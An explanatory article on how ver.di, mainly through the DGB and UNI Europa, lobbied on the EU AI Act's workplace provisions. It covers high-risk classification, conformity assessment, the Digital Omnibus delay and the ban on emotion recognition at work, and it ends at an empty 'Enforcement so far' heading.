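# ver.di's lobbying on the workplace provisions of the EU AI Act

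## Who spoke for ver.di, and how the AI Act was made

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Among other things, it regulates the software employers use to hire, assign, monitor and dismiss people, and trade unions lobbied over those provisions from the first draft onwards. One of these unions was ver.di (Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft, the United Services Union), which organises service workers in Germany. It acted mostly through larger bodies that represented many unions. Three questions recur in these bodies' papers: which workplace systems the law should treat as high-risk, whether employers may use software that infers emotions, and whether member states may protect workers more strictly than the EU does.

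Five unions merged to form ver.di in 2001. Its membership is unusually mixed. Eurofound's *Unified service sector union ver.di created* lists thirteen sections at the founding, including municipal administration (368,644 members), health and social services (352,669), post and logistics (328,191), culture, media and printing (261,250), and financial services (140,864). Retail, transport and telecommunications also had their own sections. By September 2019 the union had about two million members, according to Union Syndicale's *Ver.di*, a report from the congress where Frank Werneke succeeded Frank Bsirske as chair.

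AI reached these sectors at very different speeds. Nadine Müller, who heads ver.di's unit for innovation and good work, gives the union's own analysis of a 2022 employee survey in her slides *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung* (2023). In that analysis, 85 per cent of service workers used digital tools and 21 per cent worked with AI. The share working with AI was 41 per cent in information and communication and 37 per cent in finance and insurance. Müller's later slides add 19 per cent for transport and 15 per cent for public administration. They appear in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the record of a conference held by the HPR, the central staff council of Berlin's state administration. The survey is old by now, and it probably undercounted AI use even then, since employees cannot report an AI system they do not know about, such as one that ranked their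 job application.

What the technology does to a job varies as much. At the insurer Ergo, in an example Müller uses, one program reads medical reports in long-term care cases and works out which standard paragraphs go into the letter to the customer and which cases call for back payments. Whatever it cannot settle goes to a clerk. One clerk found the work more interesting as a result, and the department had not shrunk. The 2026 slides carry a harsher case, Lufthansa's plan to cut 4,000 jobs by 2030, with AI to streamline administration, accounting, personnel and customer service. Call centres raise a further worry, because software there can time and score every conversation. (ver.di's campaign to protect the copyright of its members in the arts and media is a separate matter.)

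### Works councils and co-determination

German employees are represented at work by elected councils, called works councils in private companies and staff councils in the public service. All employees may vote for them, whether or not they belong to a union, so the councils are not part of ver.di. The union does advise and train them, however. Its education arm, ver.di b+b, offers a seminar called *Künstliche Intelligenz* on what the AI Act means for the councils' work.

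An employer must inform the works council on some matters, also consult it on others, and obtain its agreement on a third group. This last right is co-determination in the strict sense, and if the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The most useful provision for AI is section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which predates the technology. It gives works councils co-determination over technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, and German courts apply it even to equipment that is merely capable of such monitoring. It would normally cover a chatbot that logs what each employee types, but it may not cover a system that takes over tasks without recording anyone's performance.

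In 2021 the German legislature made it easier for works councils to call in outside experts on AI. Müller thought this was not enough. ver.di wanted a binding right of co-determination over the whole process of introducing an AI system, from planning to later changes, because a system that keeps learning may differ a year later from the one the council approved.

Deutsche Telekom is an example of what a strong works council can achieve with existing rights. Haipeter et al. (2024) describe company agreements on digital technology that its group works council and management have concluded since 2016, along with a joint "AI manifesto". Under the manifesto, as Müller summarises it, an expert group with equal numbers from both sides develops a model for grading risks and recommends limits. Few service companies have a council with such resources, and a small retailer may have no council.

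An EU regulation could disturb this arrangement because it applies directly in every member state and takes precedence over conflicting national law. The German unions therefore stood to lose as well as gain from lawmaking in Brussels.

### What ver.di wanted before there was a draft

ver.di had views on digital policy long before the Commission wrote its proposal. Mühlberg (2018), in *Gemeinwohl, Demokratie und Gute Arbeit in der digitalen Gesellschaft*, presented ten principles that went back to 2008. They included stronger co-determination and a warning against leaving public services to IT lobbyists.

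Müller summarises the union's first positions specifically on AI, which date from November 2018 and May 2019. They range well beyond the workplace. ver.di asked for "red lines", such as a ban on autonomous weapons. It wanted a clearly responsible body for each AI system, strict limits on the system's permitted purposes, product liability, thorough testing, and labels on chatbots and artificial voices. It also asked for an impact assessment modelled on the one in the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which requires organisations to examine the risks to people before they begin dangerous kinds of data processing.

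ver.di also demanded that works councils and employees take part at the earliest possible stage, with access to expert advice. It wanted to require employers to carry out a *Gefährdungsbeurteilung* whenever they introduced AI. In German occupational safety law, this is an assessment of the hazards of a particular job, including mental strain. It differs from a product safety check because the same scheduling software may be harmless in one warehouse and exhausting in another. The union also wanted shorter working hours to cushion job losses, public money for part-time study, and part of the profits from AI to go into social insurance.

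In 2020 the union followed with ethical guidelines under thirteen headings. Some of these, such as robustness, transparency and data quality, could appear in almost any code of AI ethics. Others are more specific to a union, such as job security, health and employees' room to make their own decisions. Müller says the guidelines were meant to provide orientation and a checklist for people who plan, develop or buy AI systems. They were thus aimed at companies and works councils at least as much as at legislators. They also predate the AI Act and don't read well as a list of amendments to it.

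### From ver.di to Brussels

The best evidence of how ver.di tried to influence the Act is one heading in an appendix to Müller's slides of November 2023, "Politische Lobbyarbeit mit dem DGB: EU-KI-VO" (political lobbying with the DGB on the EU's AI regulation). The DGB (Deutscher Gewerkschaftsbund, the German Trade Union Confederation) represents its eight member unions, including ver.di, to governments and parliaments.

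The DGB published a position on the Commission's draft in November 2021. Oliver Suchy (2022), in *Stellungnahme zur EU-Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, set out the DGB's view for the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and argued that the Act could give companies legal certainty and make AI more widely accepted. The DGB assessed Parliament's version in *KI-Verordnung der EU* (2023) and the final text in a later publication (DGB 2024). A national confederation like the DGB can both press its own government, which has a vote in the Council of member states' ministers, and approach the European Parliament and the Commission directly.

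ver.di had a second line to Brussels through UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions, which has seven million members according to Bruegel's *Oliver Roethig*, a profile of the federation's regional secretary. Roethig also sits on the executive committee of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the umbrella body to which the DGB and its counterparts in other countries belong. ver.di's ties to UNI Europa are close. Bsirske was the federation's president while he chaired ver.di, as *Oliver Roethig and Frank Bsirske re-elected Regional Secretary and President* records, and Werneke appears as a vice-president in UNI Europa's *Elected leaders*. The election that page reports took place in March 2025, after the Act had become law, so it is no measure of ver.di's weight during the negotiations.

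UNI Europa responded to the draft within two months with its *Comments on the Commission proposal for a regulation laying down harmonized rules* (2021). The federation cited the German model of co-determination as an example of what EU law must not override. ver.di may well have suggested the example, but the document mentions no German union, and anyone in a European federation would know the model.

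Searches turn up no submission on the Act in ver.di's name and no entry for the union in the German or EU lobby register. However, the resolutions of its 2023 congress, its press releases or its website may contain a separate statement. Its absence from the German register proves little, because the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Lobbyregistergesetz* (2021) does not require unions and employers' associations to register when they seek to influence working and economic conditions, though they may do so voluntarily. Transparency Deutschland's *Novellierung des Lobbyregisters* (2023) criticised this exemption as a privilege and pointed out that the DGB discloses its lobbying costs in the EU register without any visible harm to its freedom.

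ver.di did hold an online event on the Act on 20 June 2024, as the HPR slides show. By then the Council had already adopted the law. The event belonged to a series for works councils and other interested people, and whatever participants said there came too late to change the text.

The joint route also makes it hard to say what ver.di contributed. The slogan "Gute Arbeit by Design" (good work by design), for example, is the core idea of the DGB's 2020 concept paper *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Good Work*, but in the slides Müller attaches it to a ver.di demand from 2018–2019. The confederation may have taken it from ver.di, or Müller may have added it to the older demand afterwards. Either way, the two organisations shared a programme, and a demand that reached Brussels in the DGB's name cannot be traced to one member union without further evidence.

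### A law about products

The European Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product safety law, which covers goods such as machinery and toys, rather than on labour law. In a later memorandum, the Commission describes the Act as establishing "a single market for trustworthy and human-centric artificial intelligence". A product that meets the common requirements may be sold throughout the EU.

The Act sorts AI by the risk of its use, in four tiers:

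| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Ban |
| High risk | Software for selecting job applicants | Strict requirements before sale and during use |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Duty to be transparent with users |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties |

Most of the Act's text concerns the high-risk tier, and nearly all the duties fall on two roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the design and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, and at work this is usually the employer. An employer that builds its own system for ranking applicants can be both provider and deployer.

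The person whom an AI system ranks is neither its provider nor its deployer. UNI Europa made this its first criticism in June 2021. The draft still called the deployer a "user", which suggests an employee at a screen, but the definition referred to the employer or manager. UNI Europa complained that the draft did not mention workers, gave them no right to information or consultation, and only encouraged developers to involve "stakeholders". The federation wanted union involvement to be mandatory at every stage, and a seat for unions on the board that would oversee the Act. The DGB made the related point that the draft dealt with transparency only as far as the approval of AI systems required.

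The product model suited some of the demands on ver.di's earlier list far better than others. A law can require a manufacturer to test and document its products and to label chatbots. A hazard assessment at a particular workplace, or a works council's role in planning, depends on an employer the manufacturer may never meet. Product law also leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies, which worried Müller, who judged that unions have hardly any influence in them.

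The choice of model also weakened the unions' procedural position. Under the EU treaties, the Commission must consult employers' organisations and unions before it proposes legislation on social policy. The AI Act is based on the treaty articles for the internal market and data protection, so this duty did not apply, and the unions had to lobby like everyone else. AK Europa (2024), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, counted two workers' organisations in the EU's lobby register for every hundred business organisations. AK Europa is on the workers' side, and its count does not show how many people each organisation represents, but the thirty largest lobbying budgets also all belonged to business.

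### From draft to law

The Commission drafts an EU law of this kind. The Council and the Parliament each adopt a position on the draft, and negotiators from the three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council and the Parliament must both approve that text. Outsiders have the best chance of winning a change before the two positions are fixed, so the timing of the unions' interventions matters.

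| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its draft |
| June 2021 | UNI Europa comments on the draft |
| November 2021 | The DGB publishes its position |
| September 2022 | Suchy presents the DGB's view to the Bundestag committee |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions; the DGB publishes an assessment |
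| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in the trilogue |
| May 2024 | The DGB assesses the final text; the Council adopts it |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

After the Act entered into force, its rules became binding in stages. The bans took effect first, on 2 February 2025 (AK Europa, 2025), and the requirements for high-risk systems were to follow later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to change and delay parts of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The DGB again responded on behalf of its member unions. Its *Stellungnahme zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* objected that the proposals would prolong legal uncertainty at work. Parliament adopted its position on the amending law on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

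## Which workplace AI counts as high-risk

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to systems classified as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk hiring program must manage its risks, document its design, check the quality of its data and make sure that a person can oversee it. If a program is not classified as high-risk, its provider has almost none of these duties, and an employer who uses it does not have the duties attached to high-risk systems, such as informing the workforce.

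Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses by area, and point 4 covers employment. The 2021 draft listed recruitment (advertising vacancies, screening applications, and evaluating candidates in interviews or tests), decisions on promotion and dismissal, task allocation, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance and behaviour. A system intended for one of these purposes was automatically high-risk, even if nobody had shown that the particular system was dangerous.

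### The unions' case for a longer list, and the employers' against it

The DGB, in *The German Trade Union Confederation's Position on the EU Commission's draft* (2021), approved of the category but thought the list too short. It wanted the list to cover every system intended for decisions on starting, carrying out or ending an employment relationship. Including "carrying out" would have added many systems, such as software that approves holiday requests or picks employees for a training course. The DGB also wanted high-risk status for AI that affects employees, particularly by processing their personal data.

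Another gap concerned people who work alongside machines. The EU was revising its machinery law at the same time, and that draft treated AI in safety components as high-risk and required an outside body to check it. The DGB called this a significant step forward but wanted the rules to cover all AI in human-machine interaction. For example, a warehouse robot's emergency stop is a safety component, but the software that sets the worker's pace by deciding how fast the robot brings shelves may not count as one.

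UNI Europa went further and asked for high-risk status for any AI that affects workers or working conditions. The draft allowed the Commission to add uses to Annex III later, and one criterion for doing so was an imbalance of power between the person affected and the user of the system. UNI Europa argued that employment always involves such an imbalance, and that listing a system after it had done harm would be too late.

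Employers have good reasons to prefer a short list. High-risk status costs money whether or not a system hurts anyone. With a longer list, a small firm buying software to book interview rooms would pay, through the price, for the same kind of documentation as a firm buying software to reject applicants. The authorities would also have to spread their staff over both. German employers can add that data protection law and co-determination already apply to much of this software. The DGB's personal-data criterion is especially open to these objections, since almost any office program with a login processes employees' data.

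In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which later amended the Act, the European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledged that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". They attributed this to late standards and late preparations in the member states, not to the length of the list of high-risk uses.

### From a list to a risk test

In December 2022 the Council proposed to exempt an Annex III system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The DGB replied in January 2023 that this opened huge loopholes. For example, if a program ranks 300 applicants and a personnel manager chooses whom to invite, the provider could describe the ranking as a mere aid, even though few managers would read as far as the lowest-ranked applicants.

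The DGB also objected on principle, arguing that whether an output is accessory depends on how the employer uses it, which the provider cannot know in advance. It did not want an EU regulation to settle the matter either, because this would intrude on labour law, which the Act was supposed to leave alone. It thought particular uses should be judged in the workplace itself.

The Council also narrowed the provision on task allocation, which covered all such allocation in the Commission's draft, to allocation based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A program that distributes parcels evenly among packing stations, regardless of who stands there, would no longer count as high-risk, even if it makes everyone work at an exhausting pace. The DGB warned that the change could remove all other AI for organising work from the high-risk category.

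Other parts of the Council's text could also have narrowed the Act's reach. The Council wanted to weigh a system's probable benefits when deciding whether it was high-risk, and to let the Commission delete whole areas from the annex. It also wanted to define AI as software with "elements of autonomy". The DGB feared that a lawyer could then argue that software only executes algorithms and is never truly autonomous, so the Act applies to nothing. That seems far-fetched, but the complaint about benefits is more serious, since society or the firm may benefit while an individual employee loses rights.

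In June 2023, Parliament chose a different condition, under which an Annex III system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission would explain in guidelines when this was the case. The DGB, in *KI-Verordnung der EU (AI Act)* (2023), judged the mechanism neither practicable nor sufficient. The Commission had originally wanted to require transparency in sensitive areas so that people could assess the risks. The DGB's best argument against any test like Parliament's is that it reverses this order, because a provider would have to know the risk before the duties that might reveal it applied.

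The DGB preferred to classify systems by area alone. If lawmakers insisted on looking at individual systems, it wanted every employer to assess a system's impact before using it. It drafted a sentence for Article 6 to that effect, which referred to "a risk of harm" without the word "significant". But a provider needs to know before the sale whether the high-risk requirements apply, and the employer's assessment would come too late for that.

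In October 2023, during the trilogue, the DGB (2023) proposed a graded scheme instead. All AI models would meet minimum standards, and impact assessments would be compulsory in the Annex III areas. Within those areas, the law would single out a smaller group of high-risk applications, which unions and employers would help define for the workplace. The proposal conceded something to employers, since not every workplace AI system would have carried the heaviest duties.

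The negotiators kept the Annex III list but added an exception. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, and it qualifies for this exception by meeting any one of four conditions.

| The system is intended to | Possible example at work |
|---|---|
| perform a narrow procedural task | Converting CVs into a uniform format |
| improve the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the language of a job reference that a manager has written |
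| detect patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly | Flagging that a hiring panel has begun to mark more harshly than before |
| prepare an assessment | Translating application documents |

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, such as their performance at work. Many of the systems that most worry unions, including those that score applicants or rate employees, fall under this rule.

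The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In 2021, UNI Europa had asked for a trustworthy body where others could challenge a decision to downgrade a system from high-risk. The final Act lets workers complain to the responsible authority about suspected breaches, which gives some recourse to those who know the system exists.

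Point 4 keeps the Council's narrower wording on task allocation, but it now also includes decisions that affect the terms of an employment relationship, which brings it closer to the DGB's wording, "carrying out".

### A shift planner under the draft, the DGB's demand and the final Act

A program might plan the shifts in a parcel depot and assign each worker a task. At first it uses only qualifications, so anyone with a forklift licence may get the forklift. After an update, it also uses each worker's pace, measured through the hand scanners, and starts sending the fastest workers to the busiest lanes.

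Under the 2021 draft, both versions were high-risk because both allocate tasks. The DGB's demand would have made them high-risk too, since assigning work is part of carrying out an employment relationship. It would also have required an outside body to examine the program before sale, and required the depot's operator to assess the program's effects on the workforce.

The update makes a great difference under the final Act. The version that measures pace allocates tasks by individual behaviour and monitors performance, and point 4 covers both uses. It also evaluates each person's performance from personal data, which is profiling, so no exemption is available.

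The version based on qualifications is harder to classify. A forklift licence is hardly behaviour, and it is debatable whether it is a personal characteristic. Even if it is, the provider may argue that matching licences to vehicles is a narrow procedural task. But the program also decides when people work, and working hours may count as a term of employment.

The European Commission favours a broad reading of "high-risk" in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for consultation in May 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission presumes that shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final decision. That would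 make it hard to present the ranking of 300 applicants as a mere aid. However, such guidelines do not bind the courts.

If the depot's operator adds the pace function itself, it may take on the provider's duties, because the change makes the program a high-risk system. This supports the DGB's 2021 point that employers often decide a system's purpose only when they start using it.

High-risk status requires the provider to test and document an AI program, but it does not limit how fast anyone has to work. A depot may still send its quickest workers to the busiest lanes every day. The classification leaves output rates to bargaining. UNI Europa wanted trade unions to negotiate them, and gave "average handling time" in contact centres as an example.

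### Who checks the provider

The Commission's draft left the conformity assessment of employment systems to the provider, who would check its own documentation and quality management and then declare that the system complied. The DGB acknowledged that such declarations are common in the EU's internal market but considered them far too risky for AI at work. It demanded an independent check in every case, and a new one whenever a system that keeps learning had changed substantially.

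UNI Europa made the same demand and added that the supervisors should not be private companies, whereas the "notified bodies" that test products under EU law are often commercial firms that the manufacturer pays. The federation also wanted unions to take part in the assessment and small companies to receive financial support for it.

The unions failed to end self-assessment by providers. The Council kept self-assessment, which the DGB called completely unacceptable in January 2023. By October, in its trilogue proposal, the DGB asked only that an outside check be possible as part of the employer's impact assessment. Under the final Act, providers of employment systems still assess their own products. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body.

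How much workers lost is less clear. An independent examiner might find that a hiring program rejects older applicants more often, or that its documentation describes tests nobody carried out, but would learn little about the pace of work in a particular depot. It is also unclear who would have carried out the assessments. The DGB itself saw outside assessment as a major challenge and proposed new agencies for AI at work, with expertise in occupational safety, data protection, discrimination and relations between unions and employers. The member states were late in setting up even the more modest system the Act required, so compulsory checks of all personnel software would probably have meant long queues.

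The provider also needs specific criteria to check its system against, because the Act's requirements are general. A high-risk system must be suitably accurate, for example, but the Act gives no error rate. The details come from harmonised standards, which three European organisations under private law (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. A provider may also prove compliance in another way.

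The DGB devoted an annex of its 2021 paper to this arrangement, describing its principle as "trust before control" and blaming it for many dangerous products on the EU market. It wanted the legislature to write the technical requirements for high-risk AI into law and leave only design details to standards. Müller's complaint that unions have almost no influence in the standards bodies adds a practical reason, since what counts as adequate human oversight of a dismissal decision is hardly a technical question. But Parliament would have struggled to write test methods into a statute and keep them up to date.

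The standards were late, and lawmakers cited the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The private standards bodies therefore affected when workers would be protected, as well as how.

### The DGB's verdicts and the Digital Omnibus

The DGB viewed the final text noticeably more favourably than Parliament's version. In May 2024 it welcomed a more workable mechanism and called it progress that the law now tied "significant risk" to criteria. It left open whether the additional test made sense and said a detailed assessment of the four exemptions would follow.

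Less than two years later, this cautious approval was gone. In the *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission* (2026), published in March, the DGB and its member unions called the test legally uncertain and fundamentally unsuitable for employment. They wanted to delete it and make workplace impact assessments compulsory, much as the DGB had proposed in June 2023.

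The four exemptions were an improvement on Parliament's vaguer wording, which is what the 2024 verdict compared them with. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reported that the Commission's guidelines on how to apply them had been due in February 2026. They were still missing in March. Deleting the test would end much of the uncertainty, but only by making every system on the list high-risk, which employers want to avoid.

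The March statement was prompted by the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus in the summer, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the rules for high-risk employment systems were due to apply. The *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the German text of the law, postpones the start of those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

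| Issue | Commission's proposal | Unions' demand, March 2026 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the rules for employment systems | After a Commission decision that standards and other aids are ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date | No open-ended delay | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk test in Article 6(3) | No change | Delete it and require workplace impact assessments | No change |
| Registration of systems that providers exempt | Abolish | Keep | Kept, with fewer details |
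| Relief for small firms | Extend to firms with up to 750 employees | Reject | Extended |
| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | Replace the duty with a recommendation | Keep the duty for employers | Employers must support training but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |

The unions got what they wanted on registration, but there is no evidence in the law that their statement was the cause. The law's recitals justify the register by the needs of market surveillance and public accountability. The fixed starting date is even weaker evidence of the unions' influence, because it was already the latest date in the Commission's proposal.

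The law also moves machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write equivalent rules for AI into machinery law, to apply from August 2028. Software that only optimises performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The program that sets a warehouse robot's pace is therefore even less likely to be high-risk as part of the machine than when the DGB raised the matter in 2021.

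The delay will have effects beyond its sixteen months, because the Act largely exempts older systems. A provider that lawfully sells a hiring program before 2 December 2027 may keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An employer could therefore install an exempt program in 2029. The ban on certain practices still applies to older systems, and many may lose their exemption through frequent updates. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities, where many of ver.di's members work, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

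## The ban on emotion recognition at work

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright, including inferring the emotions of people at work. Providers may sell high-risk software, by contrast, once they have met the Act's requirements.

Emotion recognition systems use biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, voice, gait or typing rhythm. Call-centre software, for example, might compare the pitch, volume and speed of a voice with recordings that people have labelled as angry or calm. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists HireVue, Cognisess, Emotiv and Cogito among the developers of such technology. Some products assess job applicants, while others monitor workers' concentration or stress, sometimes through headsets that measure brain activity.

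### What the unions asked for in 2021

The Commission's draft did not ban emotion recognition software. Article 52 only required whoever used it to inform the people exposed to it. The list of high-risk uses mentioned emotion recognition by name only for police, migration and border authorities. Employers could still have used a program that judged applicants' enthusiasm in video interviews, though it would have been high-risk because the list also covered the evaluation of candidates.

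In June 2021, UNI Europa noted that developers were combining emotion recognition with personality analysis and lie detection. It called all three highly unreliable, especially among people of different ethnic or cultural backgrounds. It criticised the draft AI Act for not prohibiting such software and for leaving unclear which high-risk category might cover it.

UNI Europa's demands concerned surveillance more generally. It wanted to stop employers from identifying or monitoring workers biometrically, for example by tracking them with face recognition. It also wanted to ban cameras in workers' homes, permanent monitoring except where it made physically dangerous work safer, and harmful practices such as "neuro-surveillance". It did not ask for a separate ban on emotion recognition, but a ban on biometric monitoring would have covered most emotion recognition at work.

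In November 2021, the DGB was worried about real-time biometric monitoring. The draft would have let the police use cameras to identify people in public places in real time, under certain conditions. The DGB demanded a ban on such monitoring, at least at work, and mentioned street cleaners, emergency crews and local transport staff, who work in public all day and whose occupations overlap with ver.di's membership. It did not mention emotion recognition, a different technology that judges how a person feels.

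The explicit calls for a ban on emotion recognition came from EU data protection bodies and civil society groups. On 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDSA in German) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDSB) called for a general ban, not only at work, in their *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme 5/2021*. They would allow some exceptions for health or research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Civil society groups led by European Digital Rights also campaigned for a general ban that year. There is no evidence that ver.di or the DGB put the idea on the agenda.

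### How the ban became law

Parliament's position of June 2023 included a ban on emotion recognition in work, education, policing and border control. The DGB welcomed the ban. ver.di commented only briefly. In her slides of November 2023, Müller listed emotion recognition, social scoring and remote biometric identification among the practices Parliament wanted to ban. She was reporting Parliament's position, so the slide is not evidence that ver.di had asked for the ban.

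The Council wanted a narrower ban than Parliament did. Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* published the list of changes the Council sought in the trilogue. The Council accepted the ban for work and education but not for police and border authorities, and its text had an exception for medical or safety reasons. The negotiators adopted both limits. Parliament and the Council disagreed far more about the police than about employers, so late lobbying by unions is unlikely to have decided the outcome of the workplace ban.

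The Council's list also included a proposal to let AI use biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as trade union membership, if the characteristic had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. The final Act bans systems that infer union membership from biometric data, although the DGB pointed out in 2024 that this ban has limits in law enforcement.

The workplace ban is now Article 5(1)(f). It prohibits the sale and use of AI systems for inferring emotions at work, so it binds both providers and employers. Lawmakers gave two main reasons. The technology is unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employees are in a weak position to resist it. The second reason is stronger, because software that could accurately tell how workers felt would remove the first objection but give employers even more power over them.

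The ban also restricts well-meaning employers. A call centre might want to offer a break to an agent who is close to tears after three abusive calls, but it may not use AI to detect that distress from the agent's voice unless an exception applies.

### What the exceptions cover

The Commission published guidelines on the banned practices in February 2025. They do not bind the courts, but they show that the Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses, but not general monitoring for stress, burnout or depression. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on it to prevent theft or fraud. Even when an exception applies, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the system must be necessary and proportionate, and the employer may not reuse the data for other purposes.

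Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions under the Act, so no exception to the ban is needed for a headband that detects from brain waves that a driver is nodding off and sounds an alarm. UNI Europa had been willing to accept permanent monitoring for safety in dangerous jobs. In May 2024 the DGB listed the two exceptions without criticising them, though it complained about a vague threshold in the separate ban on manipulative AI.

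The definition of an emotion causes more difficulty. Under the ban, software may record that a cashier is smiling but may not infer that the cashier is happy. A provider could therefore market a "smile counter" and deny that it infers anything. Wolters Kluwer also sees this risk.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes them, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that analyses employees' faces in video meetings to predict who is about to resign. *Prohibited practices*, a summary of the guidelines by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, treats intentions as covered.

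### Three programs in a call centre

An insurer's call centre might consider one program that listens to its agents, another that listens to customers, and a third that scores the agents' written chats. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives examples from the guidelines that largely settle which of these the ban covers.

| Program | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
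| Detects anger in agents' voices | Yes | It infers workers' emotions from biometric data |
| Detects anger in customers' voices | No | The customers are not at work |
| Infers agents' mood from the wording of their chats | No | Written text is not biometric data |

An employer cannot avoid the ban by using emotion recognition only on applicants, new staff or people working from home. The European Commission's guidelines cover recruitment and probation, and Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) lists monitoring voices in hybrid meetings as a banned use.

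The European Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach those responsible for personnel matters, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. This is questionable, because the Act contains no exception for training. Training and personnel decisions may also be hard to separate in a small team, where the supervisor who coaches an employee may help decide whether to extend that employee's contract.

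The second program is lawful only if the call centre makes sure that it does not track the agents as well. That is difficult when both voices are on the same line. Even if the software separates them perfectly, a manager may judge an agent's performance by whether callers regularly end their calls angrier than they began. The employer would then be monitoring the agent, which is a high-risk use, but probably not breaking the ban, since the software would not have inferred the agent's own emotions.

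Emotion recognition that the ban does not cover counts as high-risk, so the postponement of the high-risk rules applies to it too. But the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* notes. Call centres must therefore already tell callers that software is analysing their emotions. In 2021 the Commission had proposed a duty to inform everyone exposed to emotion recognition, and the final Act keeps that duty for customers.

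The legality of the third program depends on the type of data it analyses. Software that infers irritation from the way an agent types is illegal, because typing rhythm is biometric, but software that infers it from the words is not. By the same reasoning, it would seem lawful for a call centre to transcribe its calls automatically and analyse only the transcripts, although the agents might notice little difference from the banned program. The chat program may still be high-risk if the employer uses its scores to evaluate agents.

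### Monitoring that remains lawful

The unions got a ban they had not specifically demanded, but much of the monitoring they wanted to prohibit remains lawful under the Act. The ban on real-time biometric identification applies only to law enforcement, so it does not cover an employer that tracks its staff with face recognition, though the employer's system may count as high-risk. The Act also does not prohibit software that times calls, counts keystrokes or records screens.

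UNI Europa was more successful on neuro-surveillance. An employer would probably break the law by using headsets to measure office workers' concentration in order to raise their output. The guidelines interpret emotions broadly, and Wolters Kluwer counts attentiveness among the states the ban may cover.

Data protection law fills part of the gap. In a 2022 case that Future of Privacy Forum describes, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI voice analysis to recognise the emotions of employees and customers. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and held that the bank should have weighed the employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position.

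The GDPR can therefore restrict the analysis of customers' voices, which the AI Act allows. But the GDPR usually requires a judgement about each case, whereas under a ban, workers do not have to argue over whether their employer's interests outweigh their own. The Hungarian authority also treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, without expressly applying the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data.

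Consent is a weak safeguard at work, since few employees can comfortably refuse their employer. The DGB wanted employers to need both a collective agreement and individual consent before using employees' personal data in AI. The GDPR does not generally require a collective agreement.

In Germany, co-determination gives works councils a more practical means of control. Management would normally need the council's agreement to the chat program, and to the customer-voice program if its results could be linked to individual agents. The council might insist that only the agent sees the scores, or that the employer deletes them after a week. It could not authorise the program that detects anger in agents' voices, because a company agreement cannot override the ban. Agents in a call centre without a works council have no such control over the two lawful programs.

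A works council may also have to bargain for the data it needs to check a system. UNI Europa wanted union representatives to receive the results broken down by gender, age, ethnicity and regional accent, but the AI Act doesn't give unions that right. The breakdown would matter for voice software, which might mistake an unfamiliar accent for irritation.

### Enforcement so far

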